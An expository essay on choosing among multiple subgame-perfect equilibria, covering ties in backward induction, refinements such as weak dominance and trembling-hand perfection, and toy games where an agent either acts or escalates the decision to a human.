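# Choosing among several subgame-perfect equilibria: refinements, tie-breaking rules and escalation to a human as a default

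## Sequential games, backward induction and ties

In a sequential game, players move one after another, and the result for each depends on what all of them do. Examples include chess and a negotiation in which one side makes an offer that the other accepts or rejects. Game theorists usually analyse such games by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE), which is a set of plans, one for each player, in which every planned move would still be in that player's interest if the time came to make it. Some games have several SPEs, and the definition alone doesn't determine which one the players should follow.

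To choose among several equilibria, theorists impose extra requirements that discard some as implausible, compare the equilibria's payoffs, or adopt conventions for breaking ties. One possible convention applies to an agent, either a person or a computer program, that can carry out its own choice or hand the decision to a human, which is called *escalation*. Under this convention, the agent escalates whenever the two options are equally good for it. Whether this simple and seemingly prudent rule settles the choice among equilibria depends on which player is indifferent and at which point in the game.

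### Trees, plans and Nash equilibrium

*A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) defines a sequential game as a set of players, a tree with a single starting point (the root), a function that assigns a player to every point where someone must move (a decision node), and a number for each player (a payoff) at every endpoint. "Perfect information" means that whoever moves knows every earlier move. The games below all have finite trees and perfect information.

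Payoffs represent preferences, and players may care about more than money. In an example from Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory* (2015), two partners divide a business worth $100,000. The senior partner proposes either an even split or 70–30 in her own favour, and the junior partner accepts or goes to court, where legal fees would leave her with $20,000. If the junior partner cares only about money, she accepts $30,000, so the senior partner proposes 70–30. But if the junior partner resents the lopsided offer enough to prefer court, the senior partner does better to propose the even split. So a player's payoffs from two outcomes are equal only when she is indifferent between them, all things considered, which equal sums of money don't guarantee.

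A *pure strategy* is a complete plan that names one action at each of a player's decision nodes, without randomising. A player with three nodes offering three, two and four actions has 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 pure strategies. The plan covers even nodes that play will never reach if everyone sticks to the plan. Bonanno suggests that a player might plan for these nodes to guard against her own mistakes, or because she is writing instructions for someone else to carry out. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, prefer to interpret the unused parts of a plan as the other players' beliefs about what this player would do. On any of these readings, the unused parts matter because other players choose their own moves in the light of them.

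A list of strategies, one for each player, is a *strategy profile*. It fixes a single path through the tree and hence a payoff for everyone. The basic notion of stability for profiles goes back to Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*. In a Nash equilibrium no player can gain by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. Write *s* for the profile, *s*ᵢ for player *i*'s part of it, *s*₋ᵢ for everyone else's part and *p*ᵢ for player *i*'s payoff. The condition is then

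*p*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ≥ *p*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ′, *s*₋ᵢ) for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *s*ᵢ′.

The equilibrium condition is a weak inequality, so it still holds when a player could switch strategies without gaining or losing anything. Every difficulty about ties comes from this.

### Empty threats and subgame perfection

The Nash condition is too permissive for sequential games. Bonanno illustrates this with a monopolist that earns $5 million a year and a rival that is considering entering the market. If the rival stays out, it earns $1 million elsewhere. If it enters, the monopolist can start a price war, which leaves both firms with nothing, or share the market, which gives each $2 million. Both firms care only about profit.

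In one Nash equilibrium, the rival enters and the monopolist shares. In another, the rival stays out and the monopolist plans to fight any entry. Neither firm gains by switching alone from this second equilibrium, because entering would cost the rival its $1 million and the monopolist never has to carry out its plan. But the plan is a bluff, because if the rival entered anyway, the monopolist would get zero by fighting and $2 million by sharing, so it would share. The Nash condition doesn't rule out the bluff because it depends only on the payoffs that plans produce from the root, and a bad plan at an unreached node doesn't affect those payoffs.

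Any decision node, together with everything that can follow it, forms a smaller game called a *subgame*, and each player's strategy for the full game includes a strategy for it. A strategy profile is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* (SPE) if it induces a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play does not reach. The full game is itself a subgame, so every SPE is also a Nash equilibrium. In the market-entry game, the profile with the price war does not induce a Nash equilibrium in the subgame that begins after entry, so the only SPE is the one in which the entrant enters and the incumbent shares the market.

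Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965. His later paper *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* says the definition was meant to exclude disequilibrium behaviour in unreached subgames, but concedes that some difficulties with unreached parts of a game remain. He went on to propose a stricter test based on players making small mistakes.

Subgame perfection rules out empty promises as well as empty threats. In *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) describes a crisis in which two states can each press a claim or hold back, and the second state moves after seeing what the first did. The game has three Nash equilibria. In one, the second state plans to press its claim whatever the first does, even though each would get −5 if both pressed. In another, the second state plans to hold back whatever the first does, even though it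 would get 1 rather than 0 by pressing if the first held back. Subgame perfection eliminates both, leaving one equilibrium.

### Backward induction

The usual way to find an SPE is *backward induction*. It starts at a node where every action ends the game. The action that gives the mover the highest payoff there becomes part of the mover's strategy, and the node is then treated as an endpoint with that action's payoffs. The same step is repeated one node further up until the root is reached. Every node then has an action, and together these actions form a full strategy profile. Slantchev (2008), in *Game Theory*, traces this reasoning to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 argument that chess has an optimal solution.

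Every finite game with perfect information has an SPE in pure strategies. Etessami, in *Games of Perfect Information*, credits this theorem to Harold Kuhn's 1953 work. The proof uses backward induction, which can always be completed because a finite tree has a last decision to start from and at least one of finitely many actions is best.

It remains to show that the resulting profile is an SPE. Each action in it is best for its mover at that node, given later play, but an SPE also requires that no player can gain by changing several actions at once. This follows from the *one-deviation property*, which Osborne and Rubinstein prove roughly as follows. Suppose a player could gain in some subgame by changing the plan at several nodes. Among all such profitable changes, take one that alters the fewest nodes, and consider an altered node with no altered nodes after it. The change at that node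 must raise the player's payoff in the subgame that starts there. Otherwise the player could undo it, keep the gain, and have a profitable change that alters fewer nodes, which contradicts the choice of a change with the fewest. So if any change is profitable, some change at a single node is profitable too. Backward induction rules out profitable changes at single nodes, so it rules out all profitable changes.

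A subgame-perfect equilibrium is guaranteed only if the game is finite. *Solution Set 15*, a set of worked answers to Osborne and Rubinstein's exercises, contains a game with one player, who names a number that is at least 0 and less than 1 and prefers larger numbers. The game ends after one move but has no equilibrium, because whatever number the player names, a larger one is available.

A decision node is a *tie* if two or more actions there give the mover the same best payoff, given later play. At a tie, backward induction has to pick one of these actions arbitrarily, and different picks may lead to different strategy profiles. Apt and Simon therefore treat backward induction as a nondeterministic algorithm, and they prove that its possible runs generate exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria in pure strategies.

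This theorem pins down where multiplicity comes from, at least in the present class of games. If backward induction never meets a tie, every run gives the same profile and the SPE is unique. If some run meets a tie, picking the other action there gives a second profile, also an SPE. Finite games with perfect information therefore have several pure SPEs exactly when backward induction can run into a tie. (Games with simultaneous moves or no fixed end can have several for other reasons.)

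In practice, people usually state a cruder condition, which they can check by reading the payoffs off the tree. If no player is indifferent between any two outcomes, there can be no ties, and the SPE is unique. Apt and Simon weaken this condition slightly. They show that the SPE is still unique when a player is indifferent between two endpoints, provided that the player never moves at a node from which both can be reached.

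Even the weaker condition is sufficient but not necessary for a unique SPE. Suppose an agent can act, which yields payoffs of (2, 1), or escalate, which lets a human choose between (3, 2) and (3, 1), with the agent's payoff listed first. The agent is indifferent between the human's two options, and both can follow the agent's node, so the condition fails. But the human strictly prefers (3, 2), and the agent expects this and escalates to get 3 instead of 2. The SPE is unique because neither player faces a tie when choosing.

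Osborne and Rubinstein's example of two people sharing two apples shows a harmful tie. One person proposes how to share the apples and the other accepts or refuses; after a refusal nobody gets any. Each cares only about how many apples they end up with, so the responder strictly prefers to accept one or two apples but is indifferent between accepting and refusing an offer of none. If the responder would accept none, the proposer keeps both apples; if the responder would refuse, the proposer does best to offer an even split. Both strategy profiles are subgame perfect, so whether the proposer gets two apples or one depends on how the responder breaks the tie. The plan to refuse an offer of none resembles the monopolist's plan to fight, but subgame perfection does not rule it out because carrying it out leaves the responder no worse off.

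The number of equilibria can grow quickly as ties accumulate. In another of Slantchev's examples, the first player chooses among three openings and the second player replies. The replies to two of the openings are tied, so the second player has four strategies compatible with subgame perfection. Against three of these, the first player has a single best opening. Against the fourth, all three openings give the first player the same payoff, so the second player's way of breaking the old ties creates a new one. The game therefore has six pure SPEs, even though each player moves only once, and the first player's payoff ranges from 1 to 3 across them.

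### Two small games

Two games, invented for illustration, isolate the cases that matter for escalation. In both, the agent moves first and chooses either Act, which ends the game, or Escalate. After Escalate, the human chooses Approve or Block, and the game ends. Payoffs are listed as (agent, human).

| Course of play | G1 | G2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Escalate, then Approve | (3, 2) | (2, 3) |
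| Escalate, then Block | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |

Each player has one decision node and two strategies, so each game has four profiles. In the profile (Act, Block), for example, the agent acts, and the human would block if the agent escalated.

Take G1 and begin at the end. The human gets 2 from Approve and 2 from Block. This is a tie, and backward induction branches:

- Suppose the human would approve. Escalating is then worth 3 to the agent and acting is worth 2, so the agent escalates. The profile is (Escalate, Approve), with payoffs (3, 2).
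- Suppose the human would block. Escalating is now worth 0 to the agent and acting is still worth 2, so the agent acts. The profile is (Act, Block), with payoffs (2, 1).

The agent has a single best action on each branch, and the human has no third option, so these are the only pure SPEs of G1. The other two profiles are not even Nash equilibria. In (Escalate, Block), the agent gets 0 but could get 2 by acting. In (Act, Approve), it gets 2 but could get 3 by escalating.

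The human's plan to block in (Act, Block) is credible, because the human would lose nothing by blocking if the agent escalated. The threat of a price war is a bluff, although it resembles the plan to block in that both deter the other player and so are never carried out. G1 has the structure of the apple game, with the human as the responder.

In G2 the human is not indifferent. Approve pays the human 3 and Block pays 1, so the human approves in every SPE. Moving up to the root, the agent gets 2 from Act, and it also gets 2 from Escalate, because the human will approve. The tie is now the agent's, and either way of breaking it completes an equilibrium:

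- If the agent acts, the profile is (Act, Approve), with payoffs (2, 0). Switching to Escalate would leave the agent with 2, and in the subgame after Escalate the human is choosing 3 over 1.
- If the agent escalates, the profile is (Escalate, Approve), with payoffs (2, 3). Switching to Act would leave the agent with 2, and the human's choice is as before.

G2 also has a Nash equilibrium that is not subgame perfect, (Act, Block). The agent acts because it expects the human to block an escalation, and the plan to block does not lower the human's payoff as long as the agent acts. Here the plan is a bluff like the monopolist's, because blocking after an escalation would give the human 1 instead of 3. An observer watching the game could not distinguish this profile from (Act, Approve), since in both the agent acts and the game ends. Bonanno calls the moves that players actually make the *outcome*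 and the full profile the *solution*. The two profiles have the same outcome and differ only in what the human would do after an escalation.

### Local rules and equilibrium selection

A convention for dealing with multiple equilibria can do two things. *Equilibrium selection* chooses one whole strategy profile from the set of equilibria. A *local tie-breaking rule* picks an action at a single node, and only when the player who moves there is indifferent. The *escalation default*, "when indifferent between acting and escalating, escalate", is a local tie-breaking rule for the agent's node.

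In G2, the human will approve if the agent escalates. The agent gets 2 either way, so under the local rule it escalates. This leaves (Escalate, Approve) as the only equilibrium, and the human gets 3 instead of 0.

In G1 the same rule has no effect. The agent strictly prefers to escalate if it expects approval (3 versus 2) and to act if it expects a block (2 versus 0). It is not indifferent in either pure SPE, so the rule never applies. Both equilibria therefore satisfy the rule, and following it does not help the agent choose between them.

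G1 has one equilibrium in which the agent acts and another in which it escalates, but this does not mean that the agent is indifferent between acting and escalating. The agent is indifferent only if both actions give it the same expected payoff when the human's plan is held fixed, and in G1 one action is always strictly better. Comparing the two equilibria does not test for a tie because they differ in what the agent expects of the human as well as in what the agent does.

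The agent could escalate in G1 whether or not there is a tie, but that would be a different policy. If the human would block, escalating lowers the agent's payoff by 2, and the resulting profile, (Escalate, Block), is not an equilibrium. Selection in G1 has to concern whole profiles because the players could otherwise follow different equilibria. The agent would then get either 0, or 2 when it could have had 3. Such a mismatch cannot occur in G2, where the human approves in both equilibria and the agent can make the choice alone.

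A local rule can settle G1 if it applies at the human's node. If the human follows the rule "when indifferent, approve", the agent foresees approval and backward induction leads to (Escalate, Approve). With the rule "when indifferent, block", it leads to (Act, Block). The agent strictly prefers its own choice in both cases. More generally, backward induction selects a single profile if local rules cover every tie that could arise. A rule that covers only one player's ties may not be enough. The agent's designer can write the agent's rule, but the tie in G1 belongs to the human, so a rule for that tie helps only if the human follows it and the agent expects the human to do so.

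The analysis so far assumes pure strategies and an agent that is certain of what the human would do. Suppose the agent in G1 expects approval with probability *p*. Escalating is then worth 3*p* on average and acting is worth 2, so the agent is indifferent when *p* is exactly 2/3. The escalation default would apply only at that value, since at any higher *p* the agent already prefers to escalate and at any lower *p* it prefers to act.

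## Where several equilibria come from and when the choice matters

In a finite game with perfect information, only a tie can produce more than one pure SPE. But in many interactions, people move without seeing what the others are doing, or there is no fixed end. Either feature can produce several SPEs in which every player strictly prefers the planned action. A tie-breaking rule can't choose among these, because no player is indifferent.

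### Ties in payoffs

The *ultimatum game* is the apple game on a finer grid. Two people divide a dollar. The proposer claims a whole number of cents *x*, from 0 to 100. If the responder accepts, the proposer gets *x* and she gets 100 − *x*. If she rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money is indifferent between accepting and rejecting only when the proposer claims the whole dollar. The proposer claims the whole dollar if she would accept that claim, and 99 cents if she would not. These are the only two pure SPEs, with payoffs (100, 0) and (99, 1).

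The responder's way of breaking the tie is worth one cent here, whereas in the apple game it was worth half of the total. In games of this kind it is worth one unit of whatever the players are dividing, so it hardly matters when the units are small. *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen 2005) gives an example in which a plaintiff offers to settle a lawsuit. A trial would cost the defendant 60 on average, including the award and her legal fees, so she prefers to settle for any amount below 60 and is indifferent at exactly 60. If offers must be multiples of 0.01, there are two SPEs, with settlements of 60 and 59.99, a difference Rasmusen calls trivial.

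One of the two equilibria disappears if the proposer can claim any real number from 0 to 100, as in Apt and Simon's *Well-Founded Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (2021). The responder is still indifferent when he claims everything, but subgame perfection now requires her to accept. If she would reject a claim of 100, the proposer would have no best claim, because he could always gain by slightly raising any claim below 100. The game therefore has exactly one SPE, in which the proposer claims everything and the responder accepts. If he must instead claim more than 0 and less than 100, there is no SPE.

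In the continuous game, the equilibrium is unique only because the proposer must have a best claim, which requires the responder to accept an offer of zero. Moving from a discrete model to a continuous one therefore breaks the tie, but it gives the responder no more reason to accept zero than she had when the players were counting cents.

### Simultaneous moves

Now suppose that player 1 can either leave at once with a payoff of 3.5 or enter a game called the *stag hunt*, in which both players choose between A and B at the same time. A gives a high payoff only if the other player also chooses it, while B is safe. Payoffs are listed as (player 1, player 2).

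| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | (4, 4) | (0, 3) |
| Player 1 chooses B | (3, 0) | (3, 3) |

The stag hunt is a subgame, but it contains no smaller ones, because neither player knows the other's choice when making her own. Subgame perfection therefore requires only that the two choices form a Nash equilibrium. (A, A) qualifies, since a player who switched to B would get 3 instead of 4. So does (B, B), since a player who switched to A would get 0 instead of 3. Each completes a pure SPE:

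- If both would choose A, entering is worth 4 to player 1, which is more than 3.5, so she enters.
- If both would choose B, entering is worth 3, so she leaves.

No player is indifferent between her actions in either equilibrium. The smallest margin is 0.5, between entering and leaving, so both remain equilibria if every payoff changes by less than 0.25. A tie, by contrast, disappears if one of the tied payoffs changes even slightly.

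This game has several equilibria only because player 2 can't see player 1's choice. If she saw it before choosing, she would answer A with A (4 rather than 3) and B with B (3 rather than 0). Player 1 would then enter and choose A, and this would be the only SPE.

Players can also disagree about a simultaneous subgame that neither equilibrium reaches, and their expectations about it can change their payoffs. In another of Rasmusen's examples, Smith can end the game with 10 for each player. If he doesn't, Jones can end it with 20 for each, or start one of two simultaneous games. One is a prisoner's dilemma that would leave both with 0. The other has two equilibria, with payoffs to Smith and Jones of (1, 1) and (2, 30). If the players expect (1, 1), Jones prefers to take 20, so Smith lets the game continue and both get 20. If they expect (2, 30), Jones would start that game to get 30, so Smith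 ends the game at once and both get 10.

### Games with no last move

Backward induction needs a last decision to start from. In a game without one, two opposite expectations about the future can each be self-confirming. *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games* (Lescanne, 2011) studies this in the *dollar auction*, which Martin Shubik introduced in 1971. Alice and Bob take turns either adding $1 to their own bid or stopping. When one of them stops, the other gets an object worth *v* dollars, but both pay what they have bid. There is no limit on the bids.

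If *v* is greater than 1, the profile in which Alice always stops and Bob always bids is an SPE, because each player strictly prefers the planned action on every turn. When it is Alice's turn and each has bid *n*, she loses *n* if she stops. If she bids, Bob will bid too, she will stop on her next turn, and she will have lost *n* + 1. If Alice has bid anyway and it is Bob's turn, he loses *n* if he stops. If he bids, Alice will stop and he will end with *v* − (*n* + 1), which is more than −*n* because *v* exceeds 1. By the same reasoning, the profile in which Alice always bids and Bob always stops is also an SPE.

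The profile in which both always stop is not even a Nash equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to stop gains *v* − 1 by bidding once more. Lescanne writes that he first believed the opposite, and changed his mind only when he failed to prove it with a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof. He objects to earlier analyses that capped the bids, solved the capped game by backward induction and applied the answer to the uncapped game. A cap can select one of the two equilibria by fixing who has the last turn, and the uncapped game has no last turn. If the rules let Bob make one final bid and then give him the object, he makes that bid, Alice stops on the turn before it, and the only SPE has Bob always bidding. If Alice makes the final bid, their roles are reversed.

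Since stopping and bidding each belong to some SPE on every turn, Lescanne concludes that two rational players can keep bidding forever, each expecting the other to give up. He calls this *escalation*, meaning continued bidding rather than handing a decision to a human. The failure resembles the mismatch in G1, since the players again follow parts of different equilibria.

An unbounded horizon doesn't always produce several equilibria. Lescanne identified only one SPE in an endless version of the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or to let the payoffs grow. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, analyses an endless game in which two players decide simultaneously, in each round, whether to preserve a shared resource or use it up. He proves that under certain conditions, including a limit on how fast the discounted value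 of using it up can grow, the only SPE is to use it up immediately. Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, notes that an SPE is not even guaranteed to exist when each player's payoff is a long-run average over endless play.

### Finding every equilibrium outcome

For finite games with perfect information, one could find all the pure SPEs by running backward induction once for every way of breaking every tie. Seven gives a recursion that finds all their outcomes in a single pass. It works with sets of endpoints. Write *E*(*h*) for the set of endpoints that some pure SPE of the subgame starting at *h* reaches. If *h* is itself an endpoint, *E*(*h*) contains only *h*. At a decision node where player *i* moves, the recursion takes three steps:

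1. For each action *a*, find the endpoint in *E*(*ha*) that is worst for player *i*, where *ha* is the node that follows *a*.
2. Let β(*h*) be the highest of these worst payoffs.
3. Put into *E*(*h*) every endpoint *z* that belongs to some *E*(*ha*) and satisfies *p*ᵢ(*z*) ≥ β(*h*).

An outcome *z* therefore survives if and only if it pays the mover at least as much as the worst equilibrium for her in every branch. This is necessary because any equilibrium in another branch pays her at least that branch's worst equilibrium payoff, so she would switch if that payoff were higher than what *z* gives her. To show that it is also sufficient, assume that after any other action the players would follow the equilibrium that is worst for the mover. We can assume this because subgame perfection allows players to hold unrelated expectations in different branches. She then has no reason to leave the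 path to *z*, and the result is an SPE.

In G1, the human gets 2 from either action, so the threshold at the human's node is 2 and both endpoints survive. At the agent's node, the worst equilibrium payoff is 2 after Act and 0 after Escalate, since the human might block, so the threshold is 2. Act (2) and Escalate followed by Approve (3) meet this threshold, but Escalate followed by Block (0) does not. The surviving payoffs are (2, 1) and (3, 2), as before.

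A longer game from Seven shows how much of a game one tie can affect. Two players alternate through four nodes, and stopping at any of them ends the game. If player 2 continues at the fourth node, the game ends with payoffs (3, 3). The table follows the recursion and starts at the bottom of the tree.

| Node | Mover | Payoffs from stopping | Mover's worst equilibrium payoff from continuing | Threshold | Surviving payoffs |
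|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Player 2 | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 | (0, 3), (3, 3) |
| 3 | Player 1 | (2, 1) | 0 | 2 | (2, 1), (3, 3) |
| 2 | Player 2 | (3, 2) | 1 | 2 | (3, 2), (3, 3) |
| 1 | Player 1 | (2.5, 0) | 3 | 3 | (3, 2), (3, 3) |

The only tie is at node 4, where player 2 gets 3 whether she continues or stops. If she would continue there, player 1 continues at node 3, she continues at node 2, and the game ends with (3, 3). If she would stop there, player 1 would stop at node 3 to avoid getting 0. That would leave her with 1, so she stops at node 2 and gets 2. Player 2 is therefore indifferent when she chooses at node 4, but her payoff is 1 lower if player 1 expects her to stop there. G1 has the same feature, because the human gets 2 in the equilibrium with approval and 1 in the equilibrium with blocking.

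The recursion lists outcomes rather than full profiles, so its sets never contain more outcomes than the game has endpoints, even where ties multiply the profiles. Apt and Simon prove a corresponding result for whole profiles, which also covers games with infinitely many moves as long as every play ends. Neither result applies to the stag hunt, where players move simultaneously, or to the dollar auction, where play may never end. In Seven's *cautious backward induction*, which builds on the recursion, players guard against the worst that later movers might do.

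### When the choice is harmless

Having several SPEs needn't be a problem if each player gets the same payoff in all of them. Marx and Swinkels (1997), in *Order independence for iterated weak dominance*, identified a class of games in which this holds, although they were studying the repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is *weakly dominated* if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Deleting such strategies repeatedly can simplify a game, but what remains may depend on the order of deletion. Marx and Swinkels looked for games in which the order makes no difference.

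Their condition has the name *transference of decisionmaker indifference*. Apt and Simon state it in their tutorial as follows. For every player *i*, any two of her strategies *r*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ, and any strategies *s*₋ᵢ of the others,

if *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) = *p*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ), then *p*ⱼ(*r*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) = *p*ⱼ(*t*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) for every player *j*.

In some games, whenever a player is indifferent between two of her own strategies, everyone else is indifferent between them too. If such a game is finite and has perfect information, each player gets the same payoff in every pure subgame-perfect equilibrium.

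The proof uses backward induction. Suppose that within each subgame below some node, all SPEs give the same payoffs, which is trivially true at the endpoints. The player who moves at that node then compares fixed payoffs, one set for each action. If two actions are tied for best, she is indifferent between them, so by the condition every other player is too. All SPEs of the subgame that starts at this node therefore give the same payoffs, and the argument repeats up to the root. *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games* (2023) extends the result to games with infinitely many possible moves, provided that every play ends and only finitely many combinations of payoffs can occur. Without the limit on payoff combinations, the extension is still a conjecture.

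Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, always meet the condition. If a chess player can win in two ways, she is indifferent between them and so is her opponent, who loses either way. Chess has many such ties, but breaking them differently can't change the result of perfect play.

Both running examples violate the condition. In G1 the human is indifferent between approving and blocking an escalation, but the agent gets 3 from one and 0 from the other. In G2 the agent is indifferent between acting and escalating, but the human gets 0 from one and 3 from the other. The ultimatum game also violates it, because a responder who is offered nothing is indifferent between accepting and rejecting, while the proposer gets 100 if the responder accepts and 0 if the responder rejects.

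When the condition fails, the choice of equilibrium may matter, but it doesn't have to. Suppose the agent's payoff from acting in G1 were 4 instead of 2. The human would still be indifferent after an escalation, and the agent's payoff would still depend on what the human did there, so the condition would still fail. But the agent would act no matter what it expected the human to do. There would be two pure SPEs, both with payoffs (4, 1), and they would differ only in what the human would do after an escalation, which happens in neither.

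### Why exact ties occur

Exact ties can arise in the games people build, because people don't draw the payoffs at random. Game theorists often set ties aside as not *generic*, because if payoffs were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that any two would be equal would be zero.

Payoffs often come from a coarse scale. Chess has only three results but an enormous number of ways to reach them. If an agent scores outcomes with a whole number from 1 to 5, any game with more than five endpoints must have at least two with the same score. Equal scores make a tie at a decision node much more likely, though they don't always produce one.

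Shared rewards and zero payoffs have a similar effect. *Sequential Candidate Entry* (Dagaev, 2026) studies a game with both. Twelve potential candidates decide in turn whether to stand for office and what position to take on a line from 0 to 1. Voters, spread evenly along the line, vote for the nearest candidate. Those who share first place divide a prize of 1 equally, losing candidates get −1, and anyone who stays out gets 0. A candidate can choose among infinitely many positions but can get only 14 different payoffs: the twelve possible shares of the prize, 0 and −1.

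In the 1980s Martin Osborne and Amoz Kats conjectured that games of this type have a unique SPE outcome, in which the first and last players stand at the midpoint and everyone else stays out. Specialists discussed the conjecture for decades before Dagaev disproved it for twelve players by constructing an SPE with a different outcome. The construction depends on choosing equilibria for the subgames after the early moves so that the second player can take a position at 1/10 and still win a share of the prize. It does not show whether the conjectured outcome is also an SPE outcome.

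Ties also arise from indifference to other people's results. Megiddo (2023), in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, points out that a player may strictly rank everything that could happen to himself and still not care about differences that affect only others. Any two endpoints that differ only in this way are tied for him. These ties tend to matter because someone else cares about the difference. The agent in G2 is in this position.

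Finally, players create ties for one another by optimising. A proposer who wants as much as possible pushes the responder to the point where she is indifferent between accepting and refusing. Rasmusen considers whether more realistic feelings would remove the tie in the lawsuit. If the defendant resents an unfair settlement as much as she would resent losing an additional amount *k*, the plaintiff asks for exactly 60 − *k*, which leaves the defendant indifferent again.

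### Small changes at late nodes

Adjusting the payoffs slightly to remove ties can greatly change the answer that backward induction gives. Mathematicians often handle degenerate cases with such adjustments, which are usually harmless because a small change in the problem usually produces only a small change in the answer.

If the human's payoff from approving in G1 rises from 2 to 2.001, the human strictly prefers to approve, so the agent escalates, and the only SPE pays the agent 3 and the human 2.001. If that payoff falls to 1.999 instead, the human prefers to block, so the agent acts, and the only SPE pays the agent 2 and the human 1. Lowering one of the human's payoffs by 0.002 therefore changes the agent's first move and reduces each player's equilibrium payoff by about 1.

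The jump can be arbitrarily large relative to the adjustment. If an approved escalation were worth 1,000 to the agent, the same 0.002 would determine whether it got 1,000 or 2. Backward induction also passes payoffs up the tree without shrinking them, so a preference reversed at the twentieth move can change the first move as easily as one reversed at the second.

For this reason, Megiddo argues that small perturbations don't lead to a reasonable way of making decisions under indifference. In his main example, player 1 chooses between a left node and a right node, and player 2 then moves. Player 2 gets 0 on the left and 1 on the right, whatever she does. Her move decides only whether player 1 gets 1 or 0. By Seven's recursion, the worst player 1 can expect is 0 on either side, so all four endpoints are SPE outcomes.

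Suppose that changes of 0.001 in player 2's payoffs make her prefer to give player 1 his unit on the left and withhold it on the right. He then goes left, and she ends up with about 0. If the changes make her prefer the reverse, he goes right, and she ends up with about 1. Player 2 may regard a thousandth of a unit as negligible, but player 1's reaction to it can lower her payoff by nearly a whole unit. An analyst who perturbs the payoffs to get a unique answer is therefore choosing an equilibrium by choosing the direction of the perturbation, and needs some other reason to prefer that direction.

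The same sensitivity limits any rule that applies only to exact ties. If the agent's payoff from acting in G2 were 2.001 instead of 2, the agent would no longer be indifferent, so the escalation default would not apply. In the only SPE, the agent would act and the human would get 0 instead of 3. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover near-ties too, and somebody would have to decide how large a difference still counts as a tie.

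## What the standard refinements remove

Slightly changing the payoffs can break a tie in either direction, so a theorist needs a specific argument against an equilibrium to discard it. The standard arguments concern what a player should do if others might make mistakes, or what she should infer from a surprising move. In *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) call this *refinement* and distinguish it from equilibrium selection. Refinement rules out equilibria that have some fault and may leave several, while selection must end with one even if nothing is wrong with the others.

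Theorists want to keep the *self-enforcing* equilibria. In *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme (1994) calls an outcome self-enforcing if no player has an incentive to deviate when someone recommends it to all of them. The Nash condition is one way to make this precise, and each refinement adds a requirement to it.

### Weakly dominated strategies

The simplest refinement allows only *admissible* strategies, those that no other strategy weakly dominates. A player who is certain of what the others will do may lose nothing by using a weakly dominated strategy, but if she has any doubt, the strategy that dominates it is the better choice. The monopolist's plan to fight is not admissible, because sharing the market weakly dominates it.

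In G2, Act gives the agent 2 whatever the human plans. Escalate gives it 2 if the human would approve and 0 if the human would block, so Act weakly dominates Escalate. The only equilibrium in admissible strategies is (Act, Approve), in which the human gets 0 instead of 3. An agent that follows the escalation default in G2 therefore plays a weakly dominated strategy.

But the agent's only reason to avoid escalating is that the human might block, and Block is itself weakly dominated. If the agent assumes that the human would never use such a strategy and deletes Block first, Act and Escalate always give it a payoff of 2, so neither dominates the other and both SPEs remain. If the agent deletes Escalate first, only Act remains. Hillas and Kohlberg trace such conflicts to two ways of treating strategies that nobody expects, which serve to break ties under admissibility but are in some cases irrelevant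 under repeated deletion.

Dominance removes no strategies from G1. Escalate gives the agent either 3 or 0 and Act gives 2, so neither dominates the other. The human gets the same payoff from Approve as from Block whatever the agent does, so neither of these is dominated.

### Trembling hands

In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten set a stricter test by supposing that even a nearly rational player occasionally makes a mistake, as if her hand trembled. He called equilibria that pass this test "perfect" and renamed his earlier concept "subgame perfect".

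A profile *b* is *trembling-hand perfect* if some sequence of noisy profiles *b*¹, *b*², … converges to *b* and every action that *b* prescribes is optimal for its mover against every profile in the sequence. A noisy profile gives every action at every decision point a positive probability. Every node can therefore be reached, so a bad plan at even a distant node lowers its mover's expected payoff. This is why every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is an SPE, but an SPE may not be trembling-hand perfect.

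In G2, suppose that the human intends to approve but blocks by mistake with probability *e*. The agent compares two payoffs:

- Acting pays 2.
- Escalating pays 2(1 − *e*) + 0·*e* = 2 − 2*e*.

Acting is better for the agent for every positive *e*, so no sequence of noisy profiles makes escalating optimal, and (Escalate, Approve) fails. The other SPE, (Act, Approve), passes because acting is optimal for the agent and approving is optimal for the human after any escalation, with a payoff of 3 rather than 1.

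The agent's gain from acting can be tiny compared with the human's loss. If the human blocks by mistake once in a million escalations, acting raises the agent's expected payoff by 0.000002 and lowers the human's by almost 3. Rasmusen's Tremble Game has the same structure. It has two SPEs, and allowing for trembles leaves only the one in which the first player stays out, even though the other is at least as good for both players and better for one.

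Both SPEs of G1 pass. The agent's choice changes only when the probability of approval crosses 2/3, so rare mistakes by the human don't affect it in either equilibrium. The human's plan is optimal in both, because approving and blocking each give a payoff of 2 after an escalation, whatever led the agent to escalate. Allowing for small mistakes makes a player care about nodes she didn't expect to reach, but it can't break a tie between two actions that always give her the same payoff.

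### Whose mistakes count

The calculation for G2 includes mistakes by the human but assumes that acting always works. Suppose instead that acting fails with probability *h* and that a failure costs the agent *L*. Acting now pays 2 − *Lh* and escalating pays 2 − 2*e*, so the agent prefers to escalate when

*Lh* > 2*e*.

If *L* is 10, the agent escalates unless mistaken blocks are at least five times as likely as failures. Both probabilities can be as small as we like, since only their ratio matters.

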